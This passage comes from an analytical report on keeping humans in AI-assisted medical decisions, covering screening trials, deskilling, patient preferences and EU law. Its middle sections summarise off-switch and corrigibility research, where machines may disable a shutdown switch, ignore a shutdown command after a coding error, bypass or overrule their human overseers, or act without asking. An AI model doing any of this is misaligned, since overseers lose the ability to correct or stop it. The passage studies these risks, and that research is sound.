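All sixteen readers were breast radiologists, and eleven of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The trial therefore tested how to allocate expert time and doesn't show what a novice adds. If anything, it slightly weakens the case for including a junior clinician, because the scarce specialists' time went further with only a model to direct it. Other programmes have had similar results. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, Danish screening with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women with about a third less reading.

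AJMC, a managed-care publication, quotes Gommers as saying that the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work, which might shorten patients' waits. This is the best argument for rationing experts' time even when they would do slightly better on every case, because reading easy mammograms leaves them less time for other patients.

### When the expert is wrong

The same trial shows that real experts cannot be assumed correct by definition. In the group with standard double reading, two radiologists looked at almost every examination, yet 93 of the 355 cancers in the table were found only later. Some of these were probably invisible or absent at screening, so the radiologists' own error rate is lower than 26%. But radiologists in the other group, who had the AI system's help, found a larger share of cancers, which suggests that at least some of the misses were avoidable. *AI software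 as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a similar figure for Germany, where the national programme, also with double reading, detected about 70% of cancers.

Experts also differ in performance. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which one AI system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. Whether a clinic's expert is better than its model would depend on which radiologist it employs. Outside radiology, *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, some 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error.

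A clinic can estimate its experts' error rate by having two senior doctors separately assess the same sample of patients. If each doctor independently gets a fraction e of yes-or-no questions wrong, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the cases. A disagreement rate of 18% therefore suggests that each is wrong about 10% of the time. This is likely to be an underestimate, because experts with the same training share mistakes, which don't show up as disagreements.

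Choosing the right cases for review matters more when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the senior doctor is right 90% of the time, whichever patients the clinic selects. In 150 random reviews, the doctor corrects about 20 of the model's errors and changes 13 of its right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 7 or 8 correct answers. In 150 reviews of cases where the model disagrees with a junior clinician whose errors are independent of the model's, the doctor corrects 39 errors and introduces 11, a net gain of about 29. Even an expert no more accurate than the model would produce a net gain of 21 in the disagreements, but none in the random reviews. Disagreements are probably harder than average for the expert too, which would reduce these gains.

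A senior doctor who sees the model's answer before deciding may also fail to make good use of it. Doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial gained little from a model that far outscored them, and algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering by radiologists with keeping false alarms low. Whether the radiologists also discarded good advice depends on how many of the women they did not recall later turned out to have cancer.

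Experts can still serve as a standard, but the clinic should change what it records. MASAI could count the specialists' misses because a regional cancer registry and two years of follow-up identified cancers independently of the readers. The clinic could do the equivalent for early dementia by returning to a sample of patients some years later and checking whose label matched the course of the illness.

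### Where the next experts come from

The sixteen radiologists in MASAI became specialists by reading mammograms, and a senior doctor in an Alzheimer's clinic was once a junior clinician whose labels were often wrong. If a clinic replaces its junior clinicians with a model, it saves money now but removes the job in which people learn to become experts. Eventually, the mediator has no expert to send its requests to. The need to train future experts could therefore justify keeping a front-line human whose answers don't improve accuracy today.

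Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, define deskilling as a measurable decline in an ability through lack of practice or overreliance on automation. Never-skilling happens when trainees meet AI so early that they never acquire the ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, or learning the machine's errors. Only never-skilling directly threatens the supply of new experts, but deskilling is easier to study and has received most of the attention.

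Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and it was used on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after.

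The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if three months had eroded their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such a system become less focused and less motivated without it.

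There are other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed places for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search, and that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Doctors could have lost skill and the AI only partly compensated, or a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous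 kind, did not change.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Detection held steady in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The study was observational and covered only one centre. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, and suggests that the system draws attention to trivial growths. If so, the share of examinations with an adenoma may be a poor measure of the skill that matters. Deskilling among established specialists is a reasonable worry, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

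### Learning with a model at hand

Experiments on beginners are more consistent, though their tasks have little in common with medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems after being randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant that would supply answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the same final problems, people who had used it did worse and were less persistent. The experiment was short, so it may have measured a drop in effort more than a lasting loss of ability.

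Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who had asked did worse once the AI was gone. Their scores with AI also overstated what they could do without it. People who put in more effort on their own gained more ability. A clinic that judges trainees by their assisted work could therefore promote people who are not ready. An editorial discussed in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) raises the same concern about colonoscopy, where AI might hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it.

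How AI assists people affects how well they learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice than students who never had AI, but worse afterwards without it. A tutoring version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm. For the junior clinician, this favours answering before seeing the model's label, as in the mediated clinic. Answering first may do little for accuracy on the day, but it preserves the independent effort that seems to build skill.

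### Fewer beginners

Training cannot help people who are not hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the other 60% it had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

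The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Young workers lost ground where work depends on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained where it depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. As the supply argument predicts, employers still want people with experience but offer fewer of the jobs that provide it.

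Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these facts are descriptive and do not show that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says that this difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, so the 19% figure is a particularly uncertain guide to what is happening in clinics.

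If hiring did fall by that much in a medical specialty, the shortage would take a long time to notice. In a specialty of 100 experts who each work for 25 years, four would retire every year, and four trainees would replace them after ten years of training. If the specialty started taking on 19% fewer trainees, it would still have 100 experts ten years later. The number would then fall slowly to 81 over the following 25 years. If the specialty took on more trainees once patients felt the shortage, they would need another ten years to train.

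There would be no shortage of experts if demand for them fell as fast as supply, and a screening programme that needs 44% fewer readings may well need fewer radiologists. But the remaining cases would be the difficult ones, and the remaining experts would have to judge them well without years of practice on easier ones.

### Practice without live decisions

The supply argument shows that somebody has to practise, but not that beginners' answers should decide what happens to patients. Pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, and a trainee radiologist can read old mammograms whose outcomes are already known.

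For some skills, practising on old cases is better than live work. In the standard arm of MASAI, screening found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year will see about 25 cancers. A training set of 250 old examinations could contain the same number. It could also include cancers that two specialists missed, and the trainee would learn the right answer at once. In live work, the junior clinician in the Alzheimer's clinic may wait years for that feedback, if it ever comes. But a set in which one in ten women has cancer could teach trainees to expect cancer far more often than it occurs in screening.

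Other skills are harder to teach outside the clinic. An archive of brain scans contains only what somebody chose to record, so a trainee cannot use it to learn to notice that a patient's husband is answering all the questions. Trainees need real patients to learn these skills, but they don't need to make the final decision. They can examine a patient and commit to a label. The clinic can then store that label, compare it with the model's and use it to decide which patients the senior doctor should see, without letting the trainee's label alone settle a case.

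Training junior clinicians only on practice cases is hard to fund, because the clinic loses the useful work they would do if their decisions counted. A clinic that pays for the training may also see the trainee leave for a competitor that did not, so each clinic would prefer that others did the training. A health service or professional body could fund it as a shared cost. If nobody does, beginners may get training only by working in front-line jobs, where today's patients bear any loss of accuracy.

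## When the person knows the goal and the machine does not

The arguments so far concern questions with a right answer that everyone wants to find. A patient either has early dementia or does not, and the clinic can score the junior clinician and the model against the same label. Other decisions depend on what somebody wants. People with metastatic pancreatic cancer, for example, must choose between chemotherapy, which may lengthen their lives but is toxic and takes up much of the time they have left, and supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer.

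Suppose a patient can expect to live ten months with chemotherapy and six without it (the figures are invented). If the patient values a month on chemotherapy at a fraction w of a month without it, chemotherapy is the better choice when 10w is more than 6, or when w is above 0.6. A better model or a better oncologist could improve the estimates of ten and six months, but could not supply w. Two patients with identical scans might have w values of 0.4 and 0.8, in which case the first should decline chemotherapy and the second should choose it.

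Specialists and patients often disagree about such choices. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026) followed patients with this cancer at ten Dutch expert centres. Of the patients who recorded a preference, 37% had a different preference from their clinician.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the simplest version of this situation. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which is positive if the action is good for that person and negative if it is bad. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine's aim is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

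- act at once, with expected value E[U]
- switch itself off, with value 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the machine off

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result of waiting is then U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

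E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting therefore never does worse in expectation than the better of the other two options, because the person's answer reveals whether U is positive, and free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. Waiting does strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the machine is almost sure that it is good.

The game gets its name from a worry about advanced AI. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal if somebody turns it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that uncertainty about what the person wants gives the machine a reason to leave the switch alone. The same reasoning applies to a hospital system that could book a patient's chemotherapy or ask the patient first.

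### Adding human error

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring to them is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

This is more than 4 as long as e is below 0.3, so a person who is wrong a quarter of the time is still worth asking.

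If the chance of harm is only 2%, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10e, so the person must err less than 2% of the time. When gains and losses are equal, the person's error rate has to be lower than the chance that the action is harmful, which matches the odds condition for factual questions with two answers. Unequal stakes change the threshold:

| Chance of harm | Gain if good | Loss if harmful | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is better if e is below |
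|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 − 10e | 30% |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 − 10e | 2% |
| 2% | 10 | 100 | 7.8 | 9.8 − 11.8e | 17% |

Asking also interrupts people. If each question subtracts one point, the threshold in the first row falls from 30% to 20%. In the second row, asking is then never worthwhile, because even a perfect person would add only 0.2 points.

The calculation gives the person the same error rate for every action, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours keeping the person. That is reasonable for someone choosing between restaurants, but a patient who has just been diagnosed with pancreatic cancer may be least reliable when the stakes are highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a case in which the machine should not defer to the human, a driverless car taking a toddler to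 preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child would be a very poor judge of whether the car was doing it.

### How much uncertainty is justified

The case for deferring to an imperfect person depends on how uncertain the machine ought to be. For a machine whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting is

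σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow the action's real value. The second is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the machine at random.

A designer can make the machine too uncertain as well as too confident. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, and an action gains 10 if it helps and loses 10 if it harms. If the real chance of harm is 30% but the machine estimates 2%, it acts and gains 4 on average, when deferring would have gained 6. If the real chance is 2% but the machine estimates 30%, it defers and gains 8.8 instead of 9.6. Overconfidence loses more in this example, but both mistakes lower the average result. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine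 was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with machines that learn what a person likes from examples. Each machine was given 30 noisy choices between pairs of options and then had to act, do nothing or defer. Over 1,000 simulated runs, three methods that tracked their own uncertainty sometimes deferred. A fourth kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues also expect a machine to defer more often to people with conflicting values, such as longer life and fewer side effects, because those values are harder to learn.

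In this game, however, a machine that has learned a patient's wishes well has little reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the game's only source of information about U. A machine with another source might learn what it needs there and decide without the person.

### Obeying people or working out what they want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second machine can do better. For example, if someone chose the less toxic treatment in nine similar decisions and the more toxic one in the tenth, the tenth choice may have been a slip, and a machine with a record of all ten can detect it.

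Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person never errs. If it has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average as a machine that always obeys. Its advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, though it takes longer to learn from their less reliable orders.

All this depends on the machine having the right kind of model. Suppose a machine represents a patient's preferences by survival time and nausea, but the patient also cares a great deal about attending a daughter's wedding. If the patient refuses treatment the week of the wedding, the refusal doesn't fit the model, so the machine treats it as a mistake and overrules it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than machines that always obeyed.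 Machines with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than those that always obeyed. Including too many considerations is therefore much safer than including too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the machine's model. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If its model is adequate and it uses their preferred method of inference, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it keeps obeying. The test worked well in simulation, but the missing features there affected every decision. It would probably not detect a feature that first matters after the tenth order, as the wedding might.

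*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a machine ignore an instruction to shut down. The machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes it value the bad outcome at +54, and it takes the risky action whatever the person says. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain. If the same machine has a fixed rule to shut down on command, the person can get an average of 0.9.

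The fixed rule depends on one small part of the machine working, whereas deference based on uncertainty depends on the whole model of the person's preferences being roughly right. But the rule also fails if the machine can avoid situations where the person can give the command. Carey found no satisfactory fix for this.

A machine can also be uncertain and still be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The only useful next move for the person's shape also fits the other shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, that move is too weak as evidence to outweigh its belief, and it builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. This happens because the robot interprets the person's moves as if the person were working alone.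 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have it assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made the move that fits only that shape, so the ambiguous move becomes clear evidence. Speech would also solve the problem, which is a good reason to let patients state their wishes instead of inferring them from behaviour.

### When each side sees something different

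In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the machine knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

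| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine can do better by running old-system code without asking and consulting the person only about new-system code. The person answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, it can be best for the machine to bypass them some of the time. Part of the gain arises because a person who knows the machine's policy can tell from being asked that the code is for the new system.

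Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make the decision alone if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything it has seen. If the person in the example could name the operating system, the machine could run the code only when it was compatible, for an average of 2. Neither condition holds in a variant with three versions of the operating system, where giving the person more precise information raised the average from 1 to 1.33 but made the machine ask for approval less often. How often a machine asks is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

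A medical decision usually has information on both sides, since the patient knows what they value and the model may have a better idea of what the treatment will do. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies this with a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The operator values a safe retrieval at 430 points and a retrieval from a damaged shelf at −840, and believes that 30% of such shelves are damaged. From the operator's position the proposal is worth

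0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

The robot's sensors show that this shelf is damaged, but it does not know how much the operator minds a fallen load. Asking deducts 100 points. If the operator treats the question as routine, they will approve because +49 is positive. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead without asking, and the load falls. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a problem, the operator says no and the load does not fall. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for example by keeping them rare. Approval screens that appear for every action do not warn people that a particular action is dangerous.

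### Whether people judge their own interests well

One objection is that people misjudge what is good for them. Graus and colleagues cite research in which patients forgot up to 80% of what they heard in a consultation and remembered only half of the rest accurately. The error rate in the formula could easily exceed 30% for these patients.

Much of this error concerns facts, though, and a clinic can reduce it. In the Dutch study, patients received a one-page summary and access to a website about their options, and 74% also had a pause before deciding, which lasted a median of four days. Two-thirds of those who had a pause used the website, compared with 38% of those who did not. The pauses were not randomized, and few patients completed the survey about their experience, so the study cannot show that the decisions improved. But it suggests that a predictive model is better used to give patients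 good estimates and let them apply their own values.

It is also hard to say how often patients are wrong about their own values. A clinic can compare a junior clinician's dementia labels with the senior doctor's, but no expert knows the correct value of w. The 37% disagreement between patients and clinicians does not show who was mistaken, if anyone was. An apparent mistake may come from something the observer left out, as in the wedding example.

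### Whose preferences count

A more damaging objection in the junior clinician's case is that the front-line human is often not the person whose preferences matter. The off-switch game assumes that whoever holds the switch knows U. In a treatment decision, the patient is the one who knows U, so a junior clinician holding the switch has to guess it.

Clinicians are not especially good at guessing what patients want. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* cites studies in which clinicians misjudged, in about 58% of cases, how involved cancer patients wanted to be. In *Patient preferences in geriatric wards*, a survey of 289 staff, about half reported that they did not follow patients' preferences for treatment. The most common reason for not involving patients was a lack of time or resources.

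Uncertainty about the patient's goals is therefore a reason to let the patient decide. It is a reason to keep a clinician only to the extent that the clinician helps the patient decide or passes on what the patient wants. A junior clinician who spends half an hour with a patient and learns that they dread losing their independence adds information the model lacked, while one who approves the model's plan without asking adds nothing about what the patient wants.

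### Asking once and applying the answer later

A third objection is that the patient's values matter, but the patient doesn't have to be present for each decision. A clinic could record the patient's preferences, or infer them from other data, and have a model apply them. Garber and colleagues' result implies that a patient who could tell the machine everything relevant would no longer be needed to get the best outcome.

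This is a practical question in an Alzheimer's clinic, where some patients will lose the ability to decide. Relatives usually decide for them, often inaccurately and under great stress. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of training a language model on a patient's own data to predict which treatment they would have chosen. They report that an early prototype of a similar system was right up to 70.6% of the time, at least as often as relatives. In another study, a model based on interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart.

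When patients cannot decide for themselves, a model that predicts their wishes may well do better than another person's guess. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's records contain clear evidence of their wishes, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the model relies on what similar people want. This objection seems to overlook that a model might combine many weak clues that no relative has time to read.

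The worked example gives a rough test for patients who can still decide. If a prediction is right 70.6% of the time, then with equal stakes it is better to ask the patient unless they would get their own preference wrong more than 29.4% of the time. If the prediction is right 85% of the time, that threshold falls to 15%.

Recorded preferences can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Written instructions for future care often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. Broad statements are hard to apply too. *Underlying goals of advance care planning (ACP)* gives the example of a wish to keep one's dignity, which does not settle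 whether to accept a feeding tube.

*Vision* (2026) makes the same distinction with a household assistant. The assistant may have learned that someone usually wants the blinds closed in afternoon sun, but still need to ask whether they are working at the screen right now. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) raises a further risk of inferring the answer, which is that generative AI's guesses about unstated preferences may lean towards majority tastes. The model would then be wrong most often about people with unusual values. Still, many preferences are too weak to be worth a question. It is sensible to ask only once about the blinds, but a clinic should ask again before chemotherapy.

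### The value of deciding for oneself

All of these replies would weaken as predictions improved. Another reply, that making one's own decision matters apart from the result, would apply even if predictions were perfect.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. Under the first, a decision respects a patient's autonomy if it fits the patient's values, so a machine that always chose what the patient would have chosen would meet the standard. Under the second, autonomy means being informed, weighing the options and making one's own decision, and even a perfectly accurate prediction does not help a patient do that.

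Under the second idea, making the decision is itself worth something to the patient. If it is worth v points in the example, deferring is worth 7 − 10e + v, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + v/10. With a 2% chance of harm and v equal to 1, the patient can be wrong up to 12% of the time instead of 2%. Some philosophers would reject this arithmetic because they think a person's authority over their own body is not a benefit to trade against others. But anyone who accepts some trade-off has to say how large v is, and the patient is the obvious person to ask.

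Many patients want their clinician to make or share medical decisions. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools* cites a study of women with breast cancer in which 22% wanted to choose their treatment themselves, 44% wanted to decide with their clinician, and 34% wanted the clinician to decide. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 83% of 406 Ethiopian outpatients with chronic diseases agreed that their care provider should make the important medical decisions.

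Someone who lets a doctor decide has still made a choice, provided someone offered them one. They have not also agreed to let a model decide, so a clinic would have to ask about that separately. Personal autonomy lets a patient refuse treatment for dementia, but it gives them no say over facts such as whether they have it. Autonomy is therefore no reason to keep a junior clinician whose only job is to label scans.

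## Responsibility, law and public acceptance

Jarrett and colleagues assume that a person must often be responsible for a decision, which would be a reason to keep the junior clinician even if the model is more accurate. Suppose the clinic labels a woman cognitively normal, and two years later it becomes clear she already had early dementia. If her family wants somebody to answer for the mistake, they could be asking for compensation, an explanation, a corrected diagnosis, or some assurance that the clinic was entitled to decide this way. Somebody has to meet each of these demands, but it need not be the person who saw the patient.

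### What it takes to answer for a decision

Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. A hospital, a manufacturer or an insurer can afford to do that, but a junior clinician rarely can. Liability also gives whoever bears it a reason to prevent mistakes. A junior clinician may catch some of the model's individual errors, but only the clinic or the manufacturer can replace the model, pay for audits or change how readily it labels people "at risk".

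Eye screening can work without a clinician making each decision. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a system that uses eye photographs to decide which people with diabetes need to see a specialist, without requiring a clinician to interpret the images. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The manufacturer accepted liability for the system's errors. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine to find out whether the system could work without their review.

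Making the front-line human liable can also change the decisions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are legally responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute something, and so override a system that was right. It offers this as an explanation for experimental results, without evidence that isolates the effect of liability. The endocrinologist in the earlier example had the opposite incentive, because overriding the tool meant paperwork and possible liability. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether a court would be harder on someone who ignored the tool or someone who followed it.

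Giving an explanation seems to require a person more than paying compensation does. A junior clinician who chose the label can tell the family what they noticed and why it seemed harmless. If they only approved the model's label, they can say they agreed with it, but any further reasons they give may be guesses. The clinic could instead ask someone who took no part in the decision to look up what the model used and how it performs on similar patients, and then talk to the family.

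Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people want humans involved because they want decisions that others can justify to them in conversation, and concludes that automated decisions have no place in high-risk settings until machines can deliberate with people. Language models can now discuss a decision at length, which weakens the claim that only a human can explain one. Their explanations may not match what produced the decision, but the same is true of people's explanations of their own decisions. An explanation matters most when the listener can reply and somebody has the power to change the result.

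That power does not require a human in every case either. Suppose a model decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. If half of those 50 claimants appeal, along with 2% of the other 950, a reviewer receives 44 appeals, of which 25 are justified. Spending an hour on each appeal takes 44 hours. Spread over all 1,000 claims, the same time would allow less than three minutes each.

However, appeals find only the mistakes that people notice and object to. In this example, half of the errors remain, and they may mostly affect people who are too ill or too busy to appeal. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain, and a patient wrongly told that they are normal will probably be relieved. For missed dementia, the random audits and later follow-up described earlier would be more useful than a right of appeal.

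A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept its authority, even when it goes against them. A legislature or hospital board can provide some of this legitimacy by authorising a system, publishing its rules and answering for its results. People disagree about whether dignity also requires a human to decide each case, and the law has so far settled that question only in part.

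### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding, adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards.

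Stricter conditions apply to health data. If a dementia label significantly affects a patient, an Alzheimer's clinic that let its model decide alone would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law justified by substantial public interest.

The main ruling on Article 22 is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that a lender could not explain the score either, because it did not have the factors or weights.

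The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

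Putting a loan officer between the score and the customer therefore does not necessarily avoid Article 22. By the same reasoning, if a clinic nearly always follows an outside company's labels, those labels might count as the decisions. But a high rate of agreement does not show whether a person is really deciding. If a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of its answers, and someone who approved everything would differ from that reviewer in only one case out of 20. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the cases in which the model was wrong.

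Article 22 may change. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the European Commission's proposed reform of the GDPR would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed on its negotiating position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the Parliament. The existing wording applies until those talks produce a new law.

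The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text as of July 2026. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy.

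This requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not generally oblige them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exemptions for policing, migration and border control. Another article obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

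Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the general starting date, but the Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adopted new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
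| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may also limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Article 14 may never apply to a diagnostic model that a private clinic buys before August 2028 if the manufacturer never significantly changes its design. The rules on medical devices would still apply.

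### Acceptance at the price of accuracy

People may refuse to use a system unless they keep some control over it. Keeping a human involved could then be worthwhile even if this slightly lowers accuracy, because otherwise nobody would use the model.

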